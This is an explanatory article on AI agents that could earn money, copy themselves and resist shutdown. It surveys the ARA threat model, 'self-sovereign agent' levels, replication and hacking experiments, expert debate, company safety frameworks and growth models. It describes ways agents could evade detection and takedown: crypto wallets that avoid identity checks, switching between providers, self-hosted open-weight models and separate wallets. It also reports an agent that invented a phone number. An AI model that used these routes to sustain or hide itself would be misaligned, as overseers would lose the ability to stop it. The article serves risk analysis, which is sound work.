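# AI agents that earn money, persuade people and copy themselves: could they sustain themselves, and what would stop them?

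## What a self-funding, self-copying AI agent is

An autonomous economic actor is an AI agent that earns, holds and spends money to keep itself running without a human sponsor. People who work on AI safety treat it as a threat model, an account of how a harm could arise. They worry that the simplest way to stop a program, which is to stop paying for the computer it runs on, would fail if the program paid for itself. In fuller versions of the threat model, the agent also starts copies of itself on other machines and changes its methods when old ones stop working. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) acknowledged that no complete example existed in April of that year, but argued that every mechanism such an agent would need was already in use somewhere.

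### The parts of an agent

An agent is built around a model, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, that are learned in training. Anyone who has the file of weights can run the model. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their strongest models private and sell access over the internet. A customer's program sends in text and gets text back. Other developers publish their weights, and their models are called open-weight. Anyone may download the weights of one such model, *Kimi K3*, whose model card lists 2.8 trillion of them.

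A model by itself only reads and writes text. It acts through a harness, the software around it that provides tools, memory and a loop in which to use them. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) gives "Agent = model + harness" as the most popular definition and describes how the loop works. The model reads its context, which is all the text currently supplied to it, and writes a request, such as a search query in a fixed format. The harness runs the search and adds the result to the context. The model then reads the longer text and writes its next request. An agent rents a server or answers a customer's email by repeating this loop many times.

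*What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) gives a stricter definition. It requires a loop, a set of tools, some management of what enters the context, and at least one control that works whether or not the model obeys, such as a hard limit or an automatic check. Including such a control is good engineering, but someone who wanted an agent to run unsupervised could leave it out, and the software would still act. More important here, de Macedo notes that a harness does not require any particular model, so the same harness can switch from one company's model to another's.

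Much of the difference between agents running on the same software is plain text. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) lists the parts that common harnesses combine into a model's standing instructions, including an identity, a memory that carries over between sessions, directions for each tool and rules of behaviour. Developers typically write these parts in ordinary configuration files.

Inference means running a trained model to produce output. It uses compute (processors and machine time) and is an agent's main running cost. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a very active agent might generate five million tokens, or fragments of words, a day, at a cost of about $75. That is about $27,000 a year, not counting charges for the text the model reads, the server or paid tools. An agent that rents its model this way can run its harness on an ordinary laptop,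 but one that hosts a top model itself needs far more hardware. A cybersecurity director whom Bollinger and colleagues interviewed put the minimum at eight to sixteen GPUs, the specialised processors that run large models, and at seventy-two or more for "mixture of experts" models such as Kimi K3.

### How an agent might sustain itself

Suppose someone sets up an agent to repair small companies' websites for a fee. It searches for sites with visible faults and writes to their owners, offering to fix them. A customer pays into the agent's wallet, which is software holding the secret keys that control cryptocurrency. The payment might arrive as a stablecoin, a token issued by a company that ties its value to an ordinary currency. The agent uses the wallet to pay for inference and for the server that runs its harness. Whatever remains after a period's costs is its surplus. Once enough surplus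 has built up, the agent rents another server and starts a copy of itself there, and the copy looks for its own customers. When owners stop replying, or a platform bans the account, the agent tries a different approach or a different trade.

An agent would use a wallet instead of a bank account because a bank normally verifies its customer's legal identity, called a know-your-customer (KYC) check, and software has no legal identity. Qu and colleagues point out that controlling a wallet requires only holding its keys.

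The loop needs each ability for a different reason. An agent uses research to find work and to get round obstacles. Bollinger and colleagues describe a trial in which researchers asked an agent to build an iPhone app and publish it in Apple's store. It did so for about $1,000, with one human intervention that turned out to be unnecessary. Partway through, without being asked, it reorganised its workflow and cut its operating costs tenfold. It also made up a phone number when it could have asked its operators for the real one, and they noticed only when they read the logs afterwards.

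An agent can use persuasion to attract customers and to recruit people for tasks that software cannot do alone. Qu and colleagues report that online platforms already let agents hire people for errands in the physical world. The agent can pay its bills with income earned honestly or dishonestly, and it might also get computing power by breaking into machines instead of renting them. If one server goes offline, a copy on another can keep running.

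The evidence for these abilities is uneven. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to humans losing control of an AI system. They rated persuasion "weakly plausible" and autonomous replication only "speculative", the latter because the two replication studies they reviewed had conflicting results. These ratings reflect the quality of the evidence and are not probability estimates, and the review covers only systems available up to mid-2025. The review also assessed each property separately and did not try to model how they work together, but a self-funding agent needs several of them to work together for months.

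### Copying the weights or copying the harness

An agent that carries its own weights copies its prompt, its harness and the model file. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that broke into deliberately vulnerable servers and started working copies there. Once the transfer is complete, such a copy no longer needs a model provider, which handles every request and can refuse the next one. The paper describes the copy as having no external dependencies, which is true of the model, but the copy still runs on a machine that somebody owns and can unplug. The Claude and GPT models in the same experiments copied the weights of Qwen, an open-weight model, instead of their own, because a model that customers reach only over the internet cannot transfer its weights.

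Copying only an agent's text files takes far less data and time than copying a model's weights. The essay *Personality Self-Replicators* (2026) estimates that the files that make an agent built with OpenClaw, an open-source framework, distinctive total about 50 kilobytes. The rest of the harness is free to download. The weights of a model with 500 billion parameters, at two bytes each, fill a terabyte. Over a slow home connection of ten megabits per second, even a megabyte of text uploads in about a second, while the terabyte would take more than nine days.

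A copy this light doesn't include a model, so it has to send every step of its reasoning to a provider, and it stops running if the provider closes its account. If many copies share one account, they all stop together. An agent could switch providers, because its harness can work with different models. But *Personality Self-Replicators* judged in March 2026 that only the most sophisticated models could keep a long-running agent going, which left few alternatives. It expected more models, including open ones, to become capable enough. An agent with enough money could then rent GPUs, download an open-weight model and depend only on the owner of the hardware, not on a model provider.

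The distinction also affects who could notice such an agent. One specialist interviewed by Bollinger and colleagues called watching traffic to model providers "the single most reliable detection strategy available today", because so few companies serve the strongest models. But a rogue agent's requests look much like those of the many legitimate programs that use the same services. An agent running an open-weight model on its own machine has no billing relationship with a model provider, and an outside observer could see almost nothing of it.

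### The 2023 report on autonomous replication

Much of this thinking goes back to the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit organisation whose evaluations team later became METR. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, gave the name autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) to a cluster of four abilities. A system is capable of ARA to the extent that, on its own, it can:

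- earn an income, whether from freelance jobs or from cybercrime;
- turn that income, or anything else it holds, into additional compute;
- set up its weights and harness on further machines, and improve itself;
- recognise that a strategy has failed and adopt another.

Kinniment and colleagues left escaping from a developer off the list because they wanted a threshold that would still be useful if a model's weights had already leaked. Open-weight models don't require a leak, since their weights are already public.

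"Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks" tested four agents, built from OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, on twelve tasks. The researchers considered all twelve easier than autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA). The simplest was to find a password in a file system. Others were to set up a Bitcoin wallet, install an open-source language model on a rented server, and write a new language-model agent. One of the hardest was to obtain a real student's university login by phishing; the student had consented, and the researchers intercepted the emails. When a model refused a task, a human overseer rewrote the refusal and let the run continue. The experiment therefore measured whether a system can do something if it tries (capability), not whether it tries (propensity).

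Nine of the 48 attempts succeeded. All four agents found the password, two made a phone call through an online service, two looked up an election figure on Wikipedia, and one listed the BBC's most-read articles. No agent completed any of the other eight tasks. Many failures came from basic mistakes, such as repeating a command that had already failed, inventing email addresses, or wrongly deciding that credentials were invalid. In one phishing run, the agent researched a different person with the same name and produced an unconvincing login page. It then tried to sign up for web hosting, but gave up on the first company after a security check and got stuck in a loop on the second company's site. Another agent, told to make sure its own program would always restart, issued a command that would have killed the program if it had run on the same machine.

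Kinniment and colleagues concluded that these agents were "far from capable of ARA". They would not say the same of the next generation of models, because a better harness, further training or a larger model might each change the result. Three years later, researchers still use the four-part definition, but the scores are only of historical interest.

AI companies adopted the idea and later gave it less weight. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) quotes Anthropic's variant, which put more stress on exploiting software flaws and deceiving people. Air and colleagues credit METR with a 2024 threat model of "rogue replication". They also report that Anthropic at first made autonomous replication a trigger for stricter safeguards, reduced it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and removed it from the relevant thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved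 it into a research category, where it no longer holds up a release.

### Self-sovereign agents and their four levels

Qu and colleagues ask what would keep an agent running in an economy, whereas the 2023 report covered what a model could do in a test. They define a "self-sovereign agent" as a persistent AI system that sustains its own operation by acquiring and allocating resources, and that plans and acts through digital interfaces without ongoing human participation. It has four properties. Operational independence means it works without real-time oversight. Resource autonomy means it can obtain and spend enough resources to continue without a fixed sponsor. Adaptive capability means it can change its behaviour, strategies or tools as conditions change. Persistence means it can move or restart across different infrastructures, so no single party can easily shut it down.

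Unlike the other items in this list, persistence depends on the surroundings as much as on the software. The same program might be hard to shut down while hosting companies pay little attention, but easy once they cooperate. The word "sovereign" can mislead, because an agent can meet the definition without having escaped from anyone. Qu and colleagues restrict their analysis to agents that pursue goals a developer has given them, such as staying in operation or earning revenue, and that do not rewrite those goals.

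They describe four levels on the path to self-sovereignty, which differ most clearly in what would end the agent. At Level 1, the website-repair agent uses its owner's accounts and credit card. It may work unattended for days, but the owner can end it at any time by stopping the process or revoking its passwords.

An agent reaches Level 2 when it controls its own funds and its expected income at least covers its costs. It is then an autonomous economic actor and can keep running even if its owner loses interest. The hosting company can still end it by shutting down the one server it runs on, because nothing would be left running to spend the money in its wallet.

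At Level 3 the agent treats every server as disposable. It rents new ones and passes on its keys, instructions and memory, so a lineage of copies persists even when individual copies stop running. A takedown is any act that ends a running copy, such as closing an account, cutting off a server or freezing funds. A single takedown no longer stops the agent, and ending the lineage requires taking copies down faster than new ones appear. If the copies all draw on a wallet shared with the developer, the developer can cut off their funds by emptying it. Qu and colleagues expect arrangements that pay the developer a share to appear early, because developers profit from them, and consider fully separate wallets the hardest to interfere with. The lineage is also vulnerable because every copy sells the same service in the same way. If demand for website repairs dries up, extra copies add expenses without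 bringing in more income.

Level 4 is meant to remove that weakness. The agent tracks its profits, failures and bans, proposes changes to its own code or methods, tests them, adopts them and reverses the ones that do harm. It could then survive being cut off by any single host or platform, or losing one line of business, but a long run of losses or joint action by several companies and governments might still end it. The agent could also ruin itself, because, as Qu and colleagues concede, attempts at self-improvement can break what used to work, and small errors pile up over long stretches of work.

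The existing systems regarded as partial cases fall far short of a fully self-funding, self-copying agent. The best known is Truth Terminal, a chatbot that manages a social-media account and a cryptocurrency wallet. In other projects, agents with wallets produce offspring and compete. Most of these systems depend on a single source of income, typically issuing joke cryptocurrencies, and one platform could cut it off by changing its policy.

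## Four views of how likely and how dangerous such agents are

The evidence about these agents comes from partial systems and controlled tests, and people draw very different conclusions from it. Some researchers think self-funding agents are close and would be hard to stop. Security practitioners tend to expect only a few small ones. Others accept that the agents may spread but worry more about criminals with AI tools, or about AI systems inside the companies that build them. Some developers want self-funding agents to exist. These views overlap more than the tone of the debate suggests, since a population of agents could be small, impossible to get rid of and popular with its customers.

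### Near, and hard to stop

Qu and colleagues make the fullest case that such agents are possible in the near term, though they do not forecast a date. They argue that the usual reasons for expecting none to appear are too weak, and they address five of them.

Qu and colleagues argue that developers have a commercial reason to build agents they can't control. Many of the risks to a deployed agent come from platforms, which suspend accounts, limit requests and change their policies, so an agent that depends on no single platform should earn its developer more in the long run. But a developer could get this benefit without giving up control, by spreading the agent over several hosting companies and keeping the keys to its wallet. Curiosity better explains why someone would release a fully detached agent. Qu and colleagues expect some people to do so as an open-ended experiment, and they compare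 this with the beginnings of Bitcoin, the World Wide Web and the GNU free-software project.

They see more merit in the objection that an agent can't earn enough to sustain itself, which they think helps explain why no complete example exists. But one profitable niche would be enough, even if the agent sometimes lost money, and more niches become profitable as models get cheaper. Competition weakens this argument. Cheaper models also help every rival, including agents whose human sponsors handle banking and difficult customers, so prices may fall as fast as costs.

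Cloud companies, platforms and governments could try to keep such agents out, and courts could punish whoever launches one. Qu and colleagues answer that an agent can spread over several providers and countries and hold its own money, so central control "affects prevalence, not existence". Legal liability deters owners whom a court can find, but it does little against those who have lost control of the agent, abandoned it, or act from ideology or malice. These replies show that some agents would get through, but not how many, so a sceptic can accept both.

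Qu and colleagues try to close that gap by arguing that even a few agents could matter, as early malware, botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and blockchains did. But those technologies looked marginal at first and had large effects later, once they had spread to many machines and users. The comparison partly weakens their argument, because self-funding agents would also have to multiply to matter in the same way.

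Jeffrey Ladish directs Palisade Research, the safety group behind Air and colleagues' hacking and self-replication experiments. He warned The Guardian, in remarks quoted in Landymore's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, that we are fast approaching a point at which "no one would be able to shut down a rogue AI", because it would copy its own weights onto thousands of computers around the world. In Palisade's tests, though, researchers had told the models to make copies, and the copied weights were already public. A model that OpenAI or Anthropic keeps private would first have to get its own weights off the company's machines.

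The pace of improvement is harder to dismiss. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Antoine Casanova-Mazet, head of innovation at HIM Business School, called this pace the only new thing about the experiments, with the success rate of Anthropic's models rising from 6 to 81 percent within 12 months.

### Few, small and easy to notice

Casanova-Mazet was otherwise unimpressed and described the result as "a worm with a planner attached" (a worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another). Landymore quotes Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive cybersecurity, who similarly noted that malware has been copying itself for decades. O'Reilly likened the test environments to "soft jelly" and expected far less frightening results in a real company with even a medium level of monitoring.

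Much of this confidence comes from the size of the models. O'Reilly pointed out that an agent would make a lot of noise if it sent 100 gigabytes across a company's network every time it hacked a new machine. The model file in Palisade's tests was about 119 gigabytes, which would take sixteen minutes to send over a fully used one-gigabit connection. Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, told Live Science that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Claude Mythos could not feasibly replicate at present because it needs too much hardware.

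This is a good argument about break-ins, but it applies less to an agent that rents its servers. Such an agent doesn't have to cross a victim's network, and it is normal for a customer to download an open-weight model onto a rented machine. An agent that copies only its text files sends almost no data. These agents do need an account and a means of payment.

A very large model may not need a supercomputer either. In a 2024 online debate among AI safety researchers, one participant made a rough calculation for a model of about ten terabytes, split across twenty servers with eight GPUs each. Each server would pass about 32 kilobytes to the next for every token, so a connection of one gigabyte per second could carry about 30,000 tokens a second, and perhaps half that in practice. The participant thought this was borderline but probably workable. A single copy would still need all 160 GPUs, and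 the agent would have to pay for them.

It could also use a much smaller model. Zhou and Freeman (2026), who work at Anthropic, suggest in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that small models may be months away from being able to copy themselves across household devices such as smart ovens and off-brand Android TV boxes. They found that a 9-billion-parameter model could get inference running on eight of nine kinds of hardware. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) describes two further experiments. In one, the researchers ran a 26-billion-parameter model split across 15 TV boxes. In the other, GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model, completed the whole copying cycle and reached all eight cloud machines, which imitated Android devices, in four of five trials. No other open-weight model in the test did this.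 Zhou and Freeman expect a small model to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if small models keep improving at their past rate.

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the models had not replicated themselves, hacked anything or shown any agency. According to The Dispute Index, he also thought the researchers had designed the setup so that it would work. Zhou and Freeman had disclosed the main weaknesses themselves. The imitation devices had an open port that required no login, so Zhou and Freeman regard the result as an upper bound on success in the real world. The model that directed the copying ran on a separate server because the devices were too small for it, so the machines it reached could not have continued the process alone.

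The fifteen TV boxes were also extremely slow, together producing 0.39 tokens a second, or about 34,000 a day. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a very active agent produces five million tokens a day, which these boxes would need almost five months to generate. An agent running at that speed might manage to infect more devices, but it would struggle to earn money through work. It would also need less money, since the owners of the devices would be paying for its hardware and electricity.

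Zhou and Freeman expect such a replicator to take days to double its numbers. That is slow for malware, but if it doubled every three days and nobody removed any copies, one copy would become about a thousand in a month. They also doubt that anyone could stop it easily, since no single machine would control all the others. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) quotes their advice to secure vulnerable systems but also to "prepare to deal with a world where they are here to stay".

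A sceptic in the 2024 debate argued that it is hard to stop AI agents from committing crimes but relatively easy to stop them from spending the proceeds on compute. In this view, growth would make the agents easier to detect, because they would be doing more work. Others doubted that anyone could cut off the supply of compute. Suitable GPUs sit in data centres and gaming computers all over the world, nobody keeps track of them all, and agents could recruit people to obtain some. If one group of countries imposed strict rules, agents could still buy from sellers elsewhere. And if the agents worked in dozens or hundreds of separate cells, each with its own security arrangements, the discovery of one would not expose the rest. Even with ample resources, governments have struggled to eliminate insurgent groups and hacker networks.

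The participant who made most of these points claimed only that agents of roughly human ability might survive a concerted effort to remove them. This participant did not claim that rogue agents could get even 5 percent of the world's GPUs, thought that governments and companies could shut them out of most of the supply, and expected the agents' position to worsen as newer chips came under tighter control. This is not far from what the sceptics expect, but the two sides still disagree about whether anyone could eliminate a small population of agents entirely.

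### Real, but a lesser danger

How much a small surviving population matters depends partly on how capable it could become. Agents with little compute could do little research on better models, while AI companies with enormous data centres kept improving theirs. One participant argued in 2024 that a rogue agent would therefore fall steadily behind unless it was exceptionally good at acquiring resources or improving itself. A long, coordinated slowdown in AI development would hold the companies back, but governments that could organise one could presumably also cut off the agents' compute.

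Another participant thought that last step too optimistic, because cutting off every rogue agent might be considerably harder than slowing down the companies. This participant guessed that having fairly powerful AI systems at large could make a serious attempt at a slowdown 20 percent less likely to work, reducing its chance from 50 to 40 percent, for example. The number deserves little weight, but the reasoning shows how agents that never come close to matching the AI companies could still do lasting damage. A government that fears the agents already at large has a reason not to restrict its own companies.

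Estimates of the direct harm vary widely. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, says it could range from "a minor annoyance", like a particularly malicious spam bot, to costly cyberattacks, and warns that autonomous replication might be especially difficult to reverse. *Personality Self-Replicators* describes agents that copy only their text files as "not a likely existential threat". It compares their potential harm to that of computer viruses, but adds that evolution among the copies could make the problem escalate quickly.

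Many security practitioners worry more about people misusing agents than about agents acting on their own. Watkins told Live Science that the realistic near-term concern was criminals using agents to speed up familiar kinds of attack, and ranked self-replication below ransomware, stolen passwords and attacks through software suppliers. A criminal already has a goal and knows how to spend the money, so the agent doesn't have to work unaided for months.

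The two dangers may be hard to separate, however. Qu and colleagues point out that an agent told only to earn revenue might find that spam or phishing pays better than honest work, and turn to crime without anyone intending it. They think that training a model to respect legal and ethical limits would make this much less likely but would not rule it out.

Other researchers worry more about what AI systems could do inside the companies that build them. One participant in the 2024 debate suggested testing whether a model could do the security work needed to avoid shutdown, since a model that couldn't would pose little threat as an independent agent. Another agreed, but replied that the same model might cause serious problems through the access its developer had given it. An agent that a company uses for its own research may be able to reach the company's code and training runs, while an agent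 on a rented server has only what it can buy or steal. Robert Wiblin, a podcast host who covers AI safety, reports that METR concluded in 2026 that models now have the means, motive and opportunity to operate small rogue deployments inside AI companies.

### Replication in the companies' safety frameworks

The leading developers publish safety frameworks, policies that specify which capabilities would require stronger safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic have both made replication less prominent in theirs.

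OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the company tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. Biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement qualified. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists autonomous replication under "Research Categories", areas that could pose risks of severe harm but do not yet meet the criteria, and for which the company is still developing threat models and better tests. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* says the strict criteria help ensure that the most severe risks get enough attention.

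The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that defending only against dangers one can describe in detail is hopeless, and gave autonomous replication as an example. He also objected to OpenAI's decision to remove persuasion from the framework. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. A self-funding agent might well use both persuasion and replication. OpenAI's tracked categories would cover such an agent if it broke into computers, but would largely miss one that persuaded people to pay it and then rented its servers.

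Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no threshold for replication in version 3.4, which took effect on July 8. Two of its thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, and another covers AI systems that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams. The category closest to rogue agents is "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings", where "misaligned" means having goals that differ from those the developers intended. It covers systems that people rely on heavily, that can reach sensitive assets and that could commit sabotage with catastrophic consequences. In the near term, Anthropic expects this to apply mostly to systems used extensively inside major AI companies, which might interfere with the training of their successors. An agent that left to run on a rented server would lose most of those opportunities.

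Three months later, Zhou and Freeman, from the same company, published their warning about replication. They were writing about small open-weight models, which anyone can download and which Anthropic's safeguards would not restrain. A developer can conclude that replication is a poor test for its own releases and still believe that everyone else should prepare for it. But a framework for one company's models leaves nobody in charge of that preparation. Anthropic's policy includes recommendations for the whole industry, but it ties them to the same thresholds.

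### Agents as economic equals

Some people, including Sigil Wen, the developer of a project called Automaton, hope to build the self-sustaining agents that others want to prevent. In *The Agent Economy*, Xu (2026) makes the academic case for treating AI agents as "economic peers to humans". Xu regards agents' dependence on a human's legal identity as a defect, and argues that people could not supervise millions of agents by hand.

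The argument is partly about small payments. An agent might pay a tenth of a cent for one answer from a model, while a typical payment processor charges at least 30 cents to handle the payment, 300 times as much. Xu notes that some blockchain networks charge only fractions of a cent and can bundle many small payments into one.

Xu also wants software to do the work of courts. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that releases money automatically when certain conditions hold. An agent hiring another to run a computation would deposit the fee in such a contract. The hired agent would submit a cryptographic proof that it had done the work, and the contract would check the proof and pay. Agents would build a separate public record of their performance for each type of task, and could pledge their reputation as collateral for a loan. They would spend their earnings on GPU time and electricity,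 without a human financier.

The scheme suits tasks that a program can check. A contract can verify a calculation, but it can't verify that a customer is satisfied with a repaired website, and the customer would still want someone to complain to. In Xu's design, an agent can issue itself an identity as soon as it starts, so one with a bad reputation could switch to a new identity. The risk of losing a good reputation would therefore restrain an established agent more than one set up for short-term fraud.

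Xu acknowledges that nobody can shame an agent into compliance or imprison it. Qu and colleagues consider a legal substitute, a limited form of personhood like that of a company. Courts could then hear claims against an agent, and the law could require it to carry insurance or post a bond. They warn that people might use an agent to do harm and leave it to take the blame. They would therefore let the authorities freeze or seize an agent's funds, and would still hold liable anyone who materially enabled its deployment or benefited from it. These rules would make the agent safer to deal with but less independent. For Xu, the point of a self-controlled wallet is that an agent needs no institution's permission to use it.

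Qu and colleagues expect agents to make online services faster and cheaper to arrange, and to lower the pay of freelance programmers who do routine work. Neither effect requires the agent to be free of a sponsor, because a company could run the same agent, keep the bank account in its own name and charge customers the same price. Advocates of self-funding agents still have to explain what the public would gain from removing the company. Someone who agrees with Xu that nobody could supervise millions of agents might take that as a reason not to release them.

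### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement is about questions of fact, although no experiment will settle whether an agent ought to own property. One such question is whether a running copy can earn more than it costs to run when competitors with human sponsors can use the same models. If it can't, Qu and colleagues' case for honest self-funding agents fails for now. Zhou and Freeman's concern would remain, because the replicators they worry about would take their computing power from other people.

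Ladish and O'Reilly disagree about how fast agents could start new copies on well-defended machines and how fast defenders could find and remove them. Tests on servers with planted flaws can show that the copying works, but they give little evidence about either rate. For agents that rent compute, the question is whether payment companies and sellers could recognise them without turning away too many legitimate customers. Much also depends on persuasion, because those who argued in 2024 that nobody could cut off the supply of GPUs assumed that agents could recruit people to help them.

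It also matters who would start such an agent. A profit-seeking developer would probably keep some control over the money, and a court might be able to find that developer. Someone running an experiment might give up control on purpose, and a criminal would have strong reasons to hide. If a model inside an AI company set up the first copy on its own, the best chance to stop the copy would be before it left the company's computers.

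## What an agent must earn, and how fast it must spread, to survive

Whether a self-funding agent lasts depends mostly on what each copy costs to start and run, what it earns, and how long it runs before somebody stops it. Qu and colleagues turn these into two conditions: expected revenue must at least cover operating costs, and new copies must start faster than takedowns remove old ones.

### Covering the bills

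The break-even condition compares income and costs over the same period, such as a day or a week:

expected revenue ≥ inference + tools + cloud + transaction fees + retries

"Tools" means paid outside services, and "cloud" means rented servers and storage. "Transaction fees" are charges for moving cryptocurrency. "Retries" means money spent on failed attempts, such as a website repair the agent abandons halfway.

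Idle wake-ups and human help are costs that are easy to overlook. In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) ran six agents for about twelve weeks on fixed budgets and counted an agent as dead if its budget ran out. Early on, the software woke one agent every five minutes. Dozens of overnight wake-ups, at a few cents each, used up most of its daily budget, though it went back to sleep each time. The researchers then lengthened the interval. They also opened accounts for the agents and repaired failures, which the agents' budgets did not cover. An agent without a sponsor would have to buy such help or manage without it.

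An agent can cut its costs when money is short. *Autonomy vs. Guardrails* (Christopher, 2026) describes how Automaton, Sigil Wen's project, checks its wallet along with its tasks, spends less when the balance runs low and stops at zero. Spending less lets an agent run longer, but if it does so by thinking less, it may also earn less.

An agent's surplus is usually a small difference between its revenue and its costs, so a small change in either can have a large effect on it. In the essay *What happens when AI agents become self-sustaining and begin to replicate?*, an imaginary agent charges $40 to build a web page and spends $30 on inference. If a rival pushed the price down to $35, the agent would lose an eighth of its revenue but half of its surplus. An agent also needs a reserve, because one that breaks even on average can still run out of money while it waits for a customer to pay.

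### A simple model of growth

A simple model, meant only as an illustration, relates the surplus to whether copies can spread faster than they are taken down. Suppose each copy earns a surplus of s dollars a day, starting a new copy costs K dollars, and a copy lasts L days on average before takedown.

If the copies pool their savings, each contributes sL dollars over its life, which pays for sL/K new copies. The population grows when sL is greater than K. This is the same as Qu and colleagues' condition on copying, since each copy funds s/K new ones a day while takedowns remove a fraction 1/L of the population each day.

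Now suppose each copy keeps its own savings and loses them when it stops. It needs K/s days to save for its first offspring, and as long again for each one after that. If takedowns are random, so that an old copy faces the same daily risk as a new one, the chance that a copy lasts long enough to fund its nth offspring is exp(−nK/(sL)). Adding up these chances gives

mean offspring per copy = 1 / (exp(K/(sL)) − 1)

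The result is above one only if L is more than about 1.44 times K/s.

With a surplus of $2 a day and a cost of $60 per new copy, saving for one takes 30 days. The average number of offspring per copy is then:

| Average life of a copy | Pooled savings | Separate savings |
|---|---|---|
| 20 days | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| 45 days | 1.5 | 1.06 |

If copies last 20 days on average, the population shrinks whether or not they pool their savings. It starts to grow at an average life of 30 days with pooled savings, but only at about 43 days with separate savings, because many copies stop before they have saved enough to pay for another. Even with an average life of 45 days, takedowns end 49 percent of copies before day 30. If a copy stops on day 29, its $58 in savings is lost, whereas in a shared wallet that money would go towards the next copy.

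The gap in speed is larger than the table shows. At 45 days, a large population with pooled savings doubles in about two months, while one with separate savings takes more than two years. Zhou and Freeman's device-infecting replicators could double within days because they would not have to save up for hardware.

An average above one doesn't guarantee survival either. With separate savings and a 45-day life, a lineage that starts from a single copy still has about a 95 percent chance of dying out, because bad luck can end it while it has few copies. Starting with twenty copies lowers that chance to about a third. If someone launches one agent as an experiment, its lineage will probably die out, but if many people do the same, it's more likely that at least one lineage will survive.

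### Growth without income

A population can multiply for a while without earning anything. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (Dogariu and Pouwelse, 2026) simulates servers that hold Bitcoin, pay their own rent and start new servers when they can afford to. The servers follow fixed rules and use no language model. Each costs €3.27 a day.

In one run, the researchers gave the founding server €10,000 and no income. It grew into a fleet of 33 within 25 days, and no server stopped until day 49, but the last one expired on day 153. An agent that begins with a large gift or a successful theft could show the same early growth, so to judge whether it can last, an observer would need to know its income as well as how many servers start and stop.

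These servers also kept money in reserve, unlike the copies in the simple model, which spend everything they have on a new copy. A child's first month of rent cost €98, but by default a parent waited until it had roughly €520, or about 160 days' rent, so that it could still support itself afterwards.

In a second run, which did have income, Dogariu and Pouwelse let this caution vary slightly from parent to child. The less cautious servers reproduced about 50 percent faster and did not die more often, even when income stopped. That result may depend on generous funding. Half of all payments to the servers failed in the simulation, so the researchers set income at ten times the rent, and they kept the pauses in income short. Nobody was trying to remove the servers, so their main risk was running out of money for rent. If servers were also taken down at random, those with larger reserves would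 lose more money.

### Shared, separate and dual wallets

Qu and colleagues describe three ways a lineage could hold its money. In the shared arrangement, every copy pays into and draws on one wallet that the developer set up. With independent wallets, each copy keeps its own earnings and the developer has no claim on them. In the dual arrangement, each copy has a private wallet, and once its balance passes a threshold, the copy passes part of its surplus to a second wallet shared with the developer.

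The developer's share could matter a great deal when a population is barely growing. In the example with separate savings and a 45-day life, a 10 percent share would lower the average number of offspring per copy from 1.06 to 0.91, and the population would shrink. This would not happen if copies paid the developer only above a high enough threshold, because each copy could pay for its offspring first.

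Other designs pass on savings without putting everything in one wallet. Dogariu and Pouwelse's servers give each child 40 percent of the Bitcoin left after paying for the child's server, and a server with less than two days of rent left sends its remaining money to the richest server it can find. *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025) describes Spore.fun, an experiment in which a failed agent's remaining funds go back to its parent. Both final transfers work best when the agent has warning of its shutdown, as it does when a lease is about to expire. If a host suddenly cuts off a server, the money may be lost unless another copy also holds the keys.

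In Spore.fun, an agent may produce two offspring when the market value of its own cryptocurrency reaches a set level. That value depends on what traders will pay for the token, so it can rise even if the agent earns nothing from customers. Growth in the number of agents under such a rule is weak evidence that they can cover their costs.

Pooling earnings speeds up growth, but it also gives defenders a single account to freeze. A hundred copies that each earn $2 a day could start a new one about every seven hours, so the shared account might hold little when defenders freeze it. The freeze would do more damage by cutting off the money for rent and inference, and the copies would stop as their prepaid services ran out. If each copy had its own wallet, defenders would have to find the copies one at a time. Who can freeze a wallet depends on the kind of money in it. The company that issues a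 stablecoin, for example, may be able to freeze wallets that hold it.

### When numbers help and when they hurt

The simple model assumes that a copy's prospects don't depend on how many other copies exist. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) drops that assumption for agents that break into computers to start more agents. In each round, the population loses a fixed fraction of its members, and a successful break-in adds new ones in proportion to the population's current size. The population grows if the chance of success is greater than the loss fraction divided by the number of new agents a success adds per existing agent.

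The number of agents doesn't affect whether their population grows or shrinks if they work alone, but a larger group succeeds more often if its members share discoveries. In Crawley and Tanaka's example, a group of 16 succeeds 10 percent of the time but needs to succeed 20 percent of the time to replace its losses. If teamwork helps a little, a population below about 463 shrinks and a larger one grows, even though no individual agent has become more capable. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after a biologist who found that goldfish survived longer in groups.

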